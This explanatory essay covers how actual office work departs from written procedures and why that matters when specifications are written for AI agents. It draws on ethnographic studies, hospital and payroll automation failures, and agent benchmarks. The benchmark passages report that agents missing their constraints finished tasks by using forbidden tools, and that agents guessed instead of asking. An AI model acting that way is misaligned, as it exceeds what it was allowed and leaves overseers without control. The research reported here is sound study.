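# Finding out how work is really done before handing it to AI agents

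## How actual work differs from the written procedure

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Organisations give agents office work that staff used to do, such as paying invoices or handling claims. The agent specification is everything people tell an agent about the job before it starts: the objective, the instructions, the limits, the permissions to use particular systems, and the rules for asking a person. Escalation is when an agent stops and passes a case or question to a named person.

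A specification usually starts from a written procedure, the official description of how a process should run. Staff rarely work by that description alone. They also rely on habits, shortcuts and judgements that nobody wrote down, so an agent given only the procedure misses part of how the work is done.

Suppose a firm pays 10,000 supplier invoices a year, or about 40 every working day. Its written procedure has five steps: receive the invoice, match it to the purchase order, approve it, post it to the accounts, and pay it. A manager could turn this into an agent specification in an afternoon. The objective is to pay valid invoices on time, and the five steps are the instructions. The manager gives the agent access to the purchasing and accounting systems, limits how much it may pay by itself, and has it send any invoice that doesn't match its order to the head of accounts. Whether this specification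 is complete depends on how closely the five steps match the clerks' actual work, and fieldwork going back to the 1970s gives good reason to doubt that they match it closely.

### Why specifications start from the procedure

A written procedure is convenient to give an AI agent because it already exists, someone with authority has approved it, and a language model can read it as it is. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* that many organisations give the AI system only the rule for the normal case, while their staff also work by exceptions and judgement.

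The habit is much older than AI agents. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) traces it to Frederick Taylor, whose 1911 *Scientific Management* separated planning work from doing it. Managers made the plan and passed it to workers as a procedure. Computer scientists who set out to automate offices liked this view because a procedure made of steps looks a lot like a program.

Fikes and Henderson (1980), researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), argued that carrying out an office procedure is a different kind of activity from executing a program. Office workers often have to plan and solve problems on the spot, guided by the goals behind the task and open-ended knowledge of the world.

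### One overdue invoice

In the summer of 1979 Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the same centre, studied what that meant in practice by taping and transcribing conversations in the accounting office of a large corporation. The office had a seven-step procedure for paying suppliers. The purchasing staff issue an order and send a copy to accounting, where it waits in a temporary file. The receiving department marks off the goods on a list as they arrive and sends the list to accounting. When the supplier's invoice comes in the post, a clerk puts the three documents together and checks price, quantity, tax and account numbers. If everything agrees, the office pays and files the documents behind a copy of the cheque.

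Then an overdue invoice arrived for two items. The original purchase order was missing. The receiving list had eight items, all marked as delivered, but the file of paid invoices contained bills for only two others. The supplier maintained that the overdue invoice was the last one outstanding. That left four items that the firm had received but apparently had no bill or record of payment for.

The clerk and the supervisor went through the supplier's whole folder. Eventually the clerk noticed that one of the paid invoices was only the second page of a two-page bill. The tax on that page came to $117, too much for the goods it listed, so the four missing items had to be on page one. The supervisor told the clerk to phone the supplier and offer to pay the overdue invoice in return for a copy of the missing page. Once staff were satisfied that a claim like this was legitimate, they paid as though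 the record were complete and filled in the paperwork afterwards.

None of this is in the seven steps. Suchman claims that the steps describe what the file should look like at the end, and that the staff's work is to get it there from whatever mess the case presents. She adds that they are not faking anything. The orderly record is a real achievement, and it is how the office accounts for its spending. But it can mislead anyone who later tries to learn the job from it, because the finished file looks much as it would if the seven steps had simply happened in order. A modern accounting system would record the time of each entry, but not the search through the folder.

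Suchman called the study preliminary, and one episode cannot show how often such things happen. It also does not establish Suchman's further conclusion that full automation of such work is neither possible nor desirable. A present-day agent can search a payment file, notice that a tax figure is too large and write to the supplier. But the seven steps alone would not indicate that this office allows payment ahead of the paperwork when the claim is sound.

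### Plans and what people do with them

The invoice episode concerns one office, but *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) makes the general case. It opens by comparing two kinds of navigator. The European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it throughout the voyage. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by wind, waves, stars and the sound of water on the hull. The Trukese navigator can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe the course.

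Suchman claims that all purposeful action, even when planned, is fundamentally improvised in response to circumstances. A plan stated in advance has to be vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances it will meet. An account given afterwards leaves out the improvisation and presents what happened as if it had followed the plan. A written procedure is therefore a poor guide to how the work is done, and so, to some extent, is a worker's recollection of it.

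In the thesis, Suchman tests this on a photocopier with a computerised help system, whose designers had assumed that a user's actions reflect an underlying plan. The machine could not take in the user's particular circumstances, which Suchman saw as both what made the design workable and its basic limitation. An agent built on a language model, by contrast, can depart from the planned steps as it works, so it has a greater need to know the goal. A written procedure mostly lists steps and contains little about their purpose.

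### The copier technicians

The best-known evidence comes from Xerox's photocopier technicians. Julian Orr, also an anthropologist at PARC, studied them for fifteen years and described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996) as continuous, highly skilled improvisation. In *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society* (2000), he summed up the corporation's view of the job as "the directed rote repair of identical broken machines". Orr instead saw technicians looking after a three-way relationship between themselves, the machine and the customers who used it.

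An account of the technicians' work has to include the customers, because they can know things about a fault that a technician can't learn from the machine. In one case, a copier suddenly began to make very faint copies, and the technician could find no cause. As a last resort the technician changed the toner, which fixed the fault without explaining it. Then a user mentioned having refilled the toner bottle, which users were supposed to replace. The refill was for another model, in which all the electrical charges are reversed.

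The technicians also broke company rules by writing notes in their manuals, on the pages where the next person with the same problem would look. Yet according to Orr, most technicians found their own practice unremarkable, even when they knew they did both more and less than the documentation specified. This is a feature of tacit knowledge, which is what people can do or judge but do not readily put into words.

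John Seely Brown, later Xerox's chief scientist, and the historian Paul Duguid argue in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (1991) that the way people work usually differs fundamentally from what manuals, training programmes, organisation charts and job descriptions say. They add that organisations still rely on those documents when trying to understand or improve the work. They call what people do beyond the official description noncanonical practice. In *Balancing Act* (2000), a later article for managers, they argue that technicians succeed mainly by departing from the formal process, and that following it exactly would soon stop their work.

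That is probably too strong a description of an ordinary day. Orr reports that most service calls were fairly routine and that diagnosis was close to automatic, though a technician can handle a routine call without following the written procedure. Dramatic improvisations, such as the afternoon two technicians spent on a machine that gave a different error message at each failure, were the minority. For someone preparing a handover, this is more worrying than a procedure that fails every day, because everyone would notice daily failures. A procedure that works for most cases can pass a casual check and still be wrong about the rest.

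Xerox tried to record the technicians' knowledge in a shared database of repair tips called Eureka. Brown and Duguid consider it a success, with about 30,000 records and an estimated saving of $100 million. Orr, who watched technicians use it in Canada, found that almost all of them thought it useful but only about 20% had ever written a tip. To write one, a technician must first notice that some piece of ordinary work is worth reporting, then give a stranger the context that a note in a manual's margin would already have. Simply asking staff to write down what they do will produce valuable information, but only from a few of them and only about the things they happened to notice.

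### Routines change as people perform them

The gap between the written procedure and actual work may keep changing, so an organisation may not be able to measure it once and then close it. In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland argue that routines produce change as well as stability, whereas most earlier theory treated them as a source of inertia. They distinguish two aspects of any routine. The ostensive aspect is the general pattern people have in mind when they talk about "how we pay invoices". The performative aspect is the specific actions of specific people at specific times and places. In *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (2000), Feldman had already described routines that shifted as participants responded to how the previous round had turned out.

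The written procedure is a separate artefact that may or may not match either aspect. *Designing routines* (Pentland and Feldman, 2008) uses a failed software project to argue that designing artefacts is a poor way to design routines. Brown and Duguid similarly warn managers about two gaps, one between the manual and reality and another between what people think they do and what they really do. Correcting the manual by asking people how they work is therefore not enough, because they may describe what they think they do. If the way the work is done keeps drifting, a specification that was accurate at handover will not stay accurate.

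These studies are convincing evidence that actual work differs from the written procedure, and they describe the differences in detail. They provide much less evidence of how large the gap is. None of the researchers measured what share of cases departed from the procedure, so that share is still unknown for any particular process. Apart from Feldman and Pentland's work, nearly all the evidence comes from a single research centre and concerns two occupations.

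### What a procedure leaves out

The missing material is of four kinds, and Suchman's accounting office supplies an example of each.

A case is one run of the process (here, one invoice), and a *variant* is one distinct sequence of steps that cases follow. Suppliers sometimes delivered and billed a single order in instalments. This was ordinary, but the seven steps do not include how the clerks handled it. They paid for what had arrived, noted the payment in the margin of the purchase order, and put the order back in the temporary file to wait for the next shipment.

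An *exception* is a case that the written steps do not fit. The overdue invoice was one because the purchase order was missing, so the clerk had nothing to match the invoice to.

A *workaround* is a deliberate departure from the written procedure to get past an obstacle. One example is paying first and completing the file later.

An *implicit goal* is a purpose that a practice serves but no instruction states. Suchman identified two in that office: the firm should pay what it owes, and the file should show a critical outsider, such as an auditor, why each payment was justified and that it was made in an orderly way. Paying before the paperwork was complete was acceptable because it served both goals. Someone who knew the workaround but not the goals could not distinguish it from carelessness or fraud.

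Goals may also be the hardest of the four to restore once lost. *Semantics of Procedures* (Moran, Russell and colleagues, 1988) describes an attempt at PARC to put copier repair procedures on a computer and attach the reasons for their steps. The researchers concluded that the reasons were hard to add afterwards. The explanations they could reconstruct were too local, and the broader principles behind the procedure's design had disappeared. They eventually built a prototype that generated repair documentation from the engineers' design documents, which still contained the reasons. Many office procedures have no such documents.

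One invoice can involve all four kinds, but distinguishing them is still useful because they leave different traces. A variant usually appears in system records as a different order of steps. A workaround may end in a record that looks regular, and a goal isn't recorded at all.

### Three practices nobody wrote down

The firm with 10,000 invoices has its own unwritten practices. Its clerks follow the five steps, and they also do the following:

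- They hold one supplier's invoices until Thursday.
- They phone the warehouse when a delivery note is missing.
- They split some invoices between two budgets.

The clerks have followed these three practices for so long that they would not think to mention them, and the manager who wrote the agent specification has never heard of them. In the accounting system, an invoice held until Thursday goes through the same five steps in the same order as any other, only more slowly. The phone call happens outside the system. A split invoice appears as two entries where one would be normal, with no note explaining which invoices to split or why. It is also unclear whether all three practices should be kept. Any of them might protect the firm from a costly mistake, or might be left over from a problem that somebody solved years ago.

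Even a practice that affects one invoice in a hundred comes up 100 times a year in this firm. Which methods would find these three practices, and what would an agent do if it didn't know about them?

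## Automation projects that left out unwritten practice

Fieldwork shows that staff depart from the written procedure, but not that automating from the procedure does harm, since some of the missing practices may be dispensable. The best evidence on harm comes from conventional software in hospitals and payroll offices. Such software is a fairly severe test, because it can do only what its designers provided for, whereas a clerk or an AI agent may find another way. But large software projects also fail for reasons unrelated to how staff worked, and the official reports usually give several causes.

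### Order-entry software in children's hospitals

Doctors use order-entry software to type their orders for drugs and tests instead of writing them on paper. American hospitals adopted it in the early 2000s mainly to prevent medication errors. A children's hospital in Pittsburgh switched over in six days. To test whether deaths would fall, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, compared the 13 months before the switch with the 5 months after it. They studied the 1,942 children who came from other hospitals for specialised care. Before the switch, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%), and afterwards 36 of 548 did (6.57%). At the old rate, about 15 would have died after the switch. After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.94 to 5.55.

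Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, identify two changes in care after the switch. Doctors spent more time placing orders and less with the patient, and children received drugs later because the hospital now kept the drugs in the pharmacy instead of at the bedside. Doctors also used to order drugs for a critically ill child who was still on the way, so that nurses had the drugs ready when the child arrived. The new system prevented this because it accepted no orders until staff had registered the child at the hospital. A written procedure for prescribing could easily omit ordering ahead, because that practice concerns when doctors prescribe rather than how.

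A children's hospital in Seattle later installed the same product, after its leaders had worked through Pittsburgh's problems with their counterparts there. The hospital prepared standard sets of orders to make ordering faster. It also kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency and stressed that doctors and nurses should still talk face to face. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg (2006), in *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, found no change in deaths in intensive care over the 13 months after the switch, and credited the lessons from Pittsburgh.

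The two hospitals differ too much to be treated as an experiment in which the same software was installed once without regard for how staff worked and once with it. The Pittsburgh figures cover children transferred from other hospitals, many of whom needed treatment within minutes. The Seattle figures, from Del Beccaro and colleagues, cover every admission to a 20-bed intensive care unit that took about 1,100 children a year. In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), seven specialists commented on the two studies and judged them "almost non-comparable" in design and implementation. Seattle also took several precautions at once, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

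A more basic weakness of a before-and-after study is that it cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) raised this in a letter about Pittsburgh, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*. For instance, a hospital could move drugs to the pharmacy while still ordering on paper. The five months after the switch were also too short to cover every season, as the 13 months before it did, and staff may still have been learning. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients*, a later study that found no change in deaths in an emergency department, mentions this second problem.

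Studies that report good results have the same weakness. *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), from Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, reports that deaths across the hospital fell by 20% after it introduced order entry in 2007. Researchers compared 80,063 discharges before the change with 17,432 after it and estimated that 36 fewer patients had died over 18 months. Like Seattle, the hospital had adapted the software to local needs. But the confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%, and the hospital acknowledged that other initiatives may have helped. *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds*, from Becker's Hospital Review, notes that deaths there had already dropped once, after the hospital set up rapid response teams in 2005. If these are reasons to discount Stanford's fall, they also apply to Pittsburgh's rise, although it is harder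 to attribute a death rate more than doubling to other causes than a drop of a fifth.

The Pittsburgh result is also an outlier. Keene and colleagues, in *Mortality before and after initiation*, found no rise in deaths among critically ill children at another hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.32 to 1.57). They suggested that careful preparation and tailoring the system to each unit may explain this. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a 2024 review, gathered 54 results for electronic records in general. Deaths fell significantly in 23, showed no significant change in 29, and rose in 2. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled studies of order entry that excluded children and found about half as many medication errors as with paper.

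All those hospitals presumably had unwritten practices too, and most of them replaced paper without a measurable rise in deaths. So leaving out a practice probably does serious harm only in certain situations, such as the first minutes of emergency care, when staff have no time to notice the omission and make up for it.

### New errors and new workarounds

Counting only deaths misses smaller harms. For *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), the sociologist Ross Koppel and colleagues interviewed and shadowed staff at a large teaching hospital and surveyed 261 of its junior doctors. They identified 22 ways the order-entry system made medication errors more likely.

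The computer ordering screen listed doses in the sizes that the pharmacy happened to stock, but some doctors took the list as guidance. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg and the pharmacy stocked 10 mg units, they might order 10 mg. Doctors also had to renew antibiotics after a few days, and the reminders were still in the paper charts. They used to see the reminders when they wrote orders in the charts, but often overlooked them once they ordered by computer. Nobody had designed paper ordering to show doctors the reminders, so nobody thought to replace that function.

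Koppel and colleagues counted kinds of risk and measured how often doctors reported seeing them, but did not count injured patients. They also did not compare the system with paper, which has risks of its own. Their study is good evidence of how an omission can lead to an error, but it doesn't show whether the hospital was worse off overall.

Three years later, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied another safety system in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). A nurse scans a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the drug, and the system checks that they match. Using observation, interviews and override logs from five hospitals, the researchers found 15 kinds of workaround with 31 kinds of cause. The causes included soaked, chewed or missing wristbands, dead batteries, and drugs without barcodes. Nurses worked around such problems by attaching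 copies of patients' barcodes to carts, doorjambs or their own belts. They overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications.

In this case the automation came first, and the nurses developed their unwritten practice in response to it. In the logs, a scan of a barcode taped to a doorjamb can look the same as a scan of a wristband, so anyone who later uses those logs to automate the next step starts with false information about how nurses identify patients.

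### Queensland Health's payroll

In March 2010 Queensland Health, the Australian state's health department, moved its staff to a new payroll system, and many soon received the wrong pay. The pay rules were complicated. According to KPMG's *Review of the Queensland Health Payroll System* (2012), about 85,000 employees came under 12 industrial awards (binding sets of pay and conditions) and 6 agreements. These provided for more than 200 allowances and up to 24,000 combinations of pay. The department had made over 2,500 changes to the software and still needed about 130 manual workarounds.

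But awards and agreements are written down, so a system that gets them wrong has failed to implement rules that anyone could read. The unwritten part was how payroll officers used them. Officers had worked closely with particular health districts, and what they knew about the people and services there helped them interpret the pay information they received. When the department brought in the new system, it also centralised payroll. Officers then had to interpret the information without their local knowledge, much as if Suchman's accounting clerks had lost their supplier folders.

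Staff could also claim for work done up to six years earlier. The pay run began before the roster closed, so managers had to estimate hours for the last two days of each pay period. KPMG links that timing to many of the overpayments, which by 2012 were going to about 3,400 people and totalling about A$1.7 million each fortnight.

The same review lists other kinds of causes. The technical infrastructure failed, about 20,000 payroll forms were waiting when the system went live, and the department had never done a full parallel pay run, in which staff compare the old and new systems' calculations of the same pay. A parallel run would probably have exposed many missing practices without anyone having to describe them.

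*Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013) traces the project to a 2002 state plan to centralise office services under one uniform set of business rules. Such a plan leaves little room for local practice, but the official inquiry blamed public servants instead. iTnews' *IBM should never have been appointed, finds Qld payroll inquiry* reports its verdict as a "depressing account of failure" to follow good practice that the state already had. Chesterman, the judge who led the inquiry, saw no need for new rules on running projects.

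The cost of this case is easy to overstate. The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) puts the recovery at more than C$1.2 billion. KPMG's total was A$1,253.5 million over eight financial years, but A$1,008 million of that was for running the payroll, and only A$245.5 million was for repairs and planning a replacement. The failure did cause some of the running cost, because the new system needed about 500 more payroll staff than the old one.

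### Canada's Phoenix

Canada launched a new payroll system, Phoenix, in early 2016 for 290,000 federal employees in 101 departments and agencies. Phoenix had to handle more than 80,000 pay rules. The government added over 200 custom programs to handle some of those rules and to connect Phoenix to 34 personnel systems. The Auditor General of Canada found errors in the pay of about 30% of sampled employees in April 2016 and 51% a year later. Unprocessed requests at the new central pay office rose from 95,600 just before the launch to 494,500 in June 2017.

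The best evidence that the project missed unwritten practice is in *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, a study the government commissioned from the consulting firm Goss Gilroy. Departments routinely processed pay changes after the fact. More than half of all transactions concerned something at least 60 days in the past, such as a period when an employee had filled in for a superior. Phoenix worked best when staff entered changes in advance, and late entries often needed a manual adjustment.

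Managers had also been unofficially handing some of their pay duties to administrative staff and pay advisors, the specialists who processed pay. Under Phoenix, managers had to do this work themselves and on time, which took many of them by surprise. A late approval could mean late or wrong pay for the employee. The official division of duties had always assigned this work to managers, so anyone who read it would have concluded that little was changing for them.

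Most of the people Goss Gilroy consulted admitted that hardly anyone except the pay advisors understood what accurate pay required from day to day. Some project executives dismissed concerns by saying they were just "replacing a giant calculator". Goss Gilroy suspected that decision-makers undervalued the advisors' expertise because of their junior rank. The government cut about 1,200 advisor positions and set up an office of 460 advisors in Miramichi, New Brunswick, but many experienced advisors did not want to move there. Some transactions had no procedures at launch, so advisors across the government guessed how to handle them, often in different ways.

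This study relied mainly on about 40 interviews and 8 workshops, held after everyone knew that Phoenix had failed. It was not an audit, and the Auditor General of Canada's audit, *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), points to a different fault. In 2012 IBM, the main contractor, estimated that the work would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 pay functions, including the one for late requests. Auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions planned for launch and found 30 missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed testing, and nobody had retested them.

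The government knew that its departments sent in pay requests late. It had listed a function to handle them, then dropped it to stay within budget, and further interviews with clerks would not have changed that. The project team also made it hard to discover what it did not know, because it never showed departments the full list of functions and it cancelled the only pilot. Some weaknesses emerged only once people were using the system.

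The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* lists four failings in the project: underestimating complexity, cutting capacity too early, launching before it was ready, and lacking oversight. Missing knowledge of the work belongs mainly under complexity, and the loss of experienced advisors under capacity.

The government is preparing a replacement called Dayforce, and this time it is reviewing its processes first. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports that by September 2025 officials had identified 250 processes that departments must standardise and had designed standard versions of 191. Simplifying the pay rules has gone more slowly, and more than 233,000 transactions were still in the backlog.

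### Robodebt, where the rule itself was unlawful

Australia's Robodebt scheme also caused enormous harm through automation, but better knowledge of clerks' habits would not have been the main remedy. From 2015 the government compared the annual income in welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had declared each fortnight. If the two did not match and the recipient supplied no other evidence, the government spread the annual figure evenly over the year and demanded repayment of any benefit that now looked too high.

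Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight. Take someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. Averaging the income over the year assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits, and so produces a debt that the person may not owe.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not comply with the law, according to the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

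Unwritten practice played a small part in this. Compliance officers had often contacted employers for pay records before raising a debt, and an analyst who watched them would have seen how much depended on those records. But the government deliberately removed that step to save labour, and the software applied the averaging rule as intended. The scheme needed someone with the authority to reject the rule, as would an AI agent given a complete and accurate account of an unlawful process.

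### Where the popular failure rates come from

People who argue for studying a process before automating it often quote high failure rates, such as the claim that 30 to 50% of robotic process automation projects fail. Robotic process automation is software that repeats a person's clicks and keystrokes from a fixed script. The figure goes back to *Get ready for robots* (2016), a brochure in which the consultancy EY said it had seen as many as 30 to 50% of initial projects fail. EY didn't say how many projects this covered or how it defined failure, and it was selling help with such projects. People who repeat the figure usually leave out "as many as" and "initial." A failure rate for business re-engineering from the 1990s has a similar history.

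The more recent claim that 95% of AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses at industry conferences. They reported that 60% of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully put one into use. By those figures, about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the other 95% never ran one. The document also describes the 5% as a share of pilots, and newspapers repeated that version. Its data are from the first half of 2025, when AI agents could do far less than they can now.

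Challapally and colleagues name poor fit with daily operations as one reason for failure, which agrees with the payroll cases. But this is how participants explained their own results, and the researchers did not compare projects where people had studied the work with projects where they had not. Neither figure shows what share of failures is due to unwritten practice, and nobody appears to have measured it.

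### A test for blaming unwritten practice

After a failure it is easy to find some practice that the designers missed, since every workplace has plenty. To hold one responsible, an investigator needs to establish three facts:

- Staff followed the practice before the change.
- The specification left it out.
- Leaving it out produced the error.

The cases in hospitals, payroll and welfare meet these conditions unevenly.

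| Practice | Staff followed it before | Specification left it out | Omission produced the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh: ordering drugs before the child arrives | Yes | Yes, the software did not allow it | Plausible, but other changes came at the same time |
| Queensland: interpreting pay information with local knowledge | Yes | Yes | Probably contributed, by an unknown amount |
| Phoenix: sending in pay requests late | Yes | No, executives listed the function and then postponed it | Yes, in many cases |
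| Phoenix: other staff doing managers' pay duties | Yes | Apparently | Plausible, but nobody counted the cases |
| Robodebt: asking employers for pay records | Often | Yes, deliberately | In part, but the averaging rule was unlawful anyway |

None of them meets all three criteria with certainty. Together they are good evidence that leaving out unwritten practice can cause serious errors, but weak evidence that it is the usual reason automation fails. Interviews and better records help when nobody knew about a practice, but when somebody chose to drop it, the project needs a person who can refuse to launch.

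The hardest thing to establish afterwards is whether the omission caused the errors, but an organisation with good records can often do it. Suppose the firm with 10,000 invoices hands them to an AI agent, and the agent gets 60 wrong in the first year. The clerks used to split 400 invoices a year between two budgets, but the specification did not mention this. If 45 of the errors are among those 400, the error rate is about 11% for them and under 0.2% for the rest, so the missing practice is a likely cause. If only two or three are, the firm should look for another cause. Even 45 errors would not prove that the omission was to blame, because split invoices may be harder, and the clerks may have got many of them wrong too. The firm can check the clerks' old error rate on the same kind of invoice. It can also add the splitting rule to the specification, rerun the 400 invoices without making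 any payments, and count how many of the 45 errors remain.

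## What AI agents do when instructions leave something out

An AI agent that meets a gap in its instructions has more choices than the hospital and payroll software did. Suppose the firm with 10,000 invoices gives one to its agent that the clerks would have split between two budgets, and the agent specification doesn't mention splitting. The agent could do any of the following:

- Guess from general knowledge, and charge the department that placed the order, as most firms would.
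- Follow the instruction literally, and post the invoice as a single entry.
- Look for the answer in earlier entries for the same supplier.
- Ask someone in accounts which budget to use.
- Stop, and leave the invoice for a person to handle.

An agent that guesses would probably make the same wrong entry as one that follows the instruction literally. An agent can do either without detecting that anything is missing, but it needs some sign of a gap before it can look for more information, ask or stop.

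### Removing a requirement from a task

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents do when a task's instructions are incomplete. It uses 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting the permissions on a directory. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either vague or absent. Constraints are permitted actions and rules on access and approval, which make up much of a company policy.

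Five models attempted every version: DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM-5.3. Each model ran in four harnesses, which are the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tools. There were three attempts for each combination of version, model and harness, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers scored the agent against the complete task, including requirements it had not been given.

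| Missing from the task | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When instructions leave out the goal, people usually notice the failure because the work isn't done. When instructions left out the constraints, agents finished as often as they did with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule, so a manager who only counted finished tasks would miss the problem.

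The zero is partly due to the study's design. The researchers supplied tools that broke the hidden rules, and it is hard to blame an agent for breaking a rule it was never given. In an office, many unstated rules would never come up in a given case. Still, general good sense did not lead these agents to avoid the forbidden tools. When the constraints were vague instead of absent, agents succeeded in 33.7% of runs, so even a vague rule is much better than none.

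Success also varied from one attempt to the next. V4 Flash, which did best on the incomplete versions overall, succeeded in 39.9% of cases at least once in three attempts, but in only 11.0% all three times. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood what its instructions left out.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five configurations of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 groups of tasks in running software systems. The tasks were based on real incidents and varied in how clear the aim was, how precisely the instruction identified its target, and how much damage a wrong action could do. A vague target was the main reason that agents acted on the wrong thing. Signs that an action could do a lot of damage had only a weak effect.

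### Conventions that nobody documented

In those experiments, the researchers created the gaps themselves. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied gaps that had arisen naturally in 25 real software projects from specialised fields. It used a set of programming tasks called KoCo-Bench and counted a task as solved only if the agent's code passed every test. OpenHands, a widely used coding agent, solved 19.1% of the tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3.2.

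The agent may not have found the relevant code, so the researchers gave it the source of every function that the correct answer relied on. The score rose by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. They then had the agent explore the project and summarise what it had learned about those functions. Adding these summaries raised the score by only a further 4.8% in relative terms.

One task was to write a function that sets up a question-answering engine, which searches a collection of documents for relevant passages. The agent's code ran without an error and failed every test, because the project had two conventions that nobody had stated:

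- The project puts each user's question into a template before converting it into numbers for the search. Passages have to go through the same template, or questions and passages no longer match well. The agent left the template out, and the search got worse without any warning.
- The function must also register its language model in a shared list, because other parts of the program look it up there. The agent didn't register it, so those parts silently used a default model.

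Nothing the agent could observe indicated that its instructions had left something out. Every function it called worked as documented. The agent never looked for either convention, and its recorded reasoning contains no sign that it suspected a gap.

Most of the conventions that Jiang and colleagues studied are implicit in the records, though nobody has spelled them out. The paper's description of them as tacit knowledge that exists only in developers' minds therefore seems too strong. The part of the program that handles questions did use the template, so someone who compared the two parts could have worked out the rule. The researchers also recovered many conventions without interviewing any developers. This is encouraging for an organisation with good records, but less so for one whose clerks settle things by phone.

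Their method has the agent practise on important functions in the project. They delete the code inside each function and have the agent rewrite it from a description. They then run the old and new versions on the same inputs and show the agent where the results differ. The agent gets up to three rounds of revision, and if it still can't match the original, they show it the original code. It then writes notes on the conventions it missed, including when each note applies and the evidence for it. Later, when the agent opens a piece of code during real work, the system automatically displays the relevant notes, because an agent that doesn't know it is missing something would not search for them.

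With the notes, the share of tasks solved rose from 19.1% to 32.1%. The best rival method reached 27.5%. The score fell to 27.5% when the notes came from reading the code instead of from practice, and to 28.2% when the agent had to retrieve the notes by search. Most of the published percentages fit a set of 131 tasks, so each drop is only five or six tasks, too few to rank the parts of the method with confidence. The overall gain of 17 tasks is more convincing. On a separate set of bug-fixing tasks in scientific software, the gain was smaller, from 27.2% to 31.2%.

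Two engineers checked 75 of the notes and rated them 4.28 out of 5 on average for truthfulness. About a third were business rules specific to the project. The agent still failed two thirds of the original tasks, so either the notes missed many conventions or much of the difficulty had other causes.

### What makes an agent look, ask or stop

Training that rewards an agent only for finished tasks probably encourages it to guess, since asking a question doesn't finish a task. Developers can reward good questions instead. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained this way that asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. On a mix of vague and complete instructions, it was 83.95% accurate at judging whether it needed to ask. Some other agents asked questions at a similar rate but were considerably worse at judging when one was necessary.

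Questions also take up people's time. In the firm with 40 invoices a day, an agent that asked one question per invoice would interrupt the accounts staff 40 times daily. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines this burden in software tasks with missing information, where an agent could question a simulated user once before starting. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, asked 5.1 questions on average. CLARITI, a model trained to prefer relevant questions that the user could answer, matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% with 3.0 questions. Asking more often did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

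How often agents ask for clarification can depend as much on the harness as on the model. Huang and colleagues found that agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in one harness, NullClaw, but in only 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three. Agents sometimes asked what they were supposed to produce but rarely asked about constraints. Nobody answered their questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing each run that included a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. By that estimate, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

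Instructions can push an agent towards any of the five responses. "Carry out exactly these steps" encourages it to follow them literally. The firm's rule that unmatched invoices go to the head of accounts makes it stop. A developer can encourage the agent to look for what's missing by telling it where to look. In one coding test, OpenAI had its model GPT-6 Astra read the project's instructions, inspect nearby code and follow established conventions.

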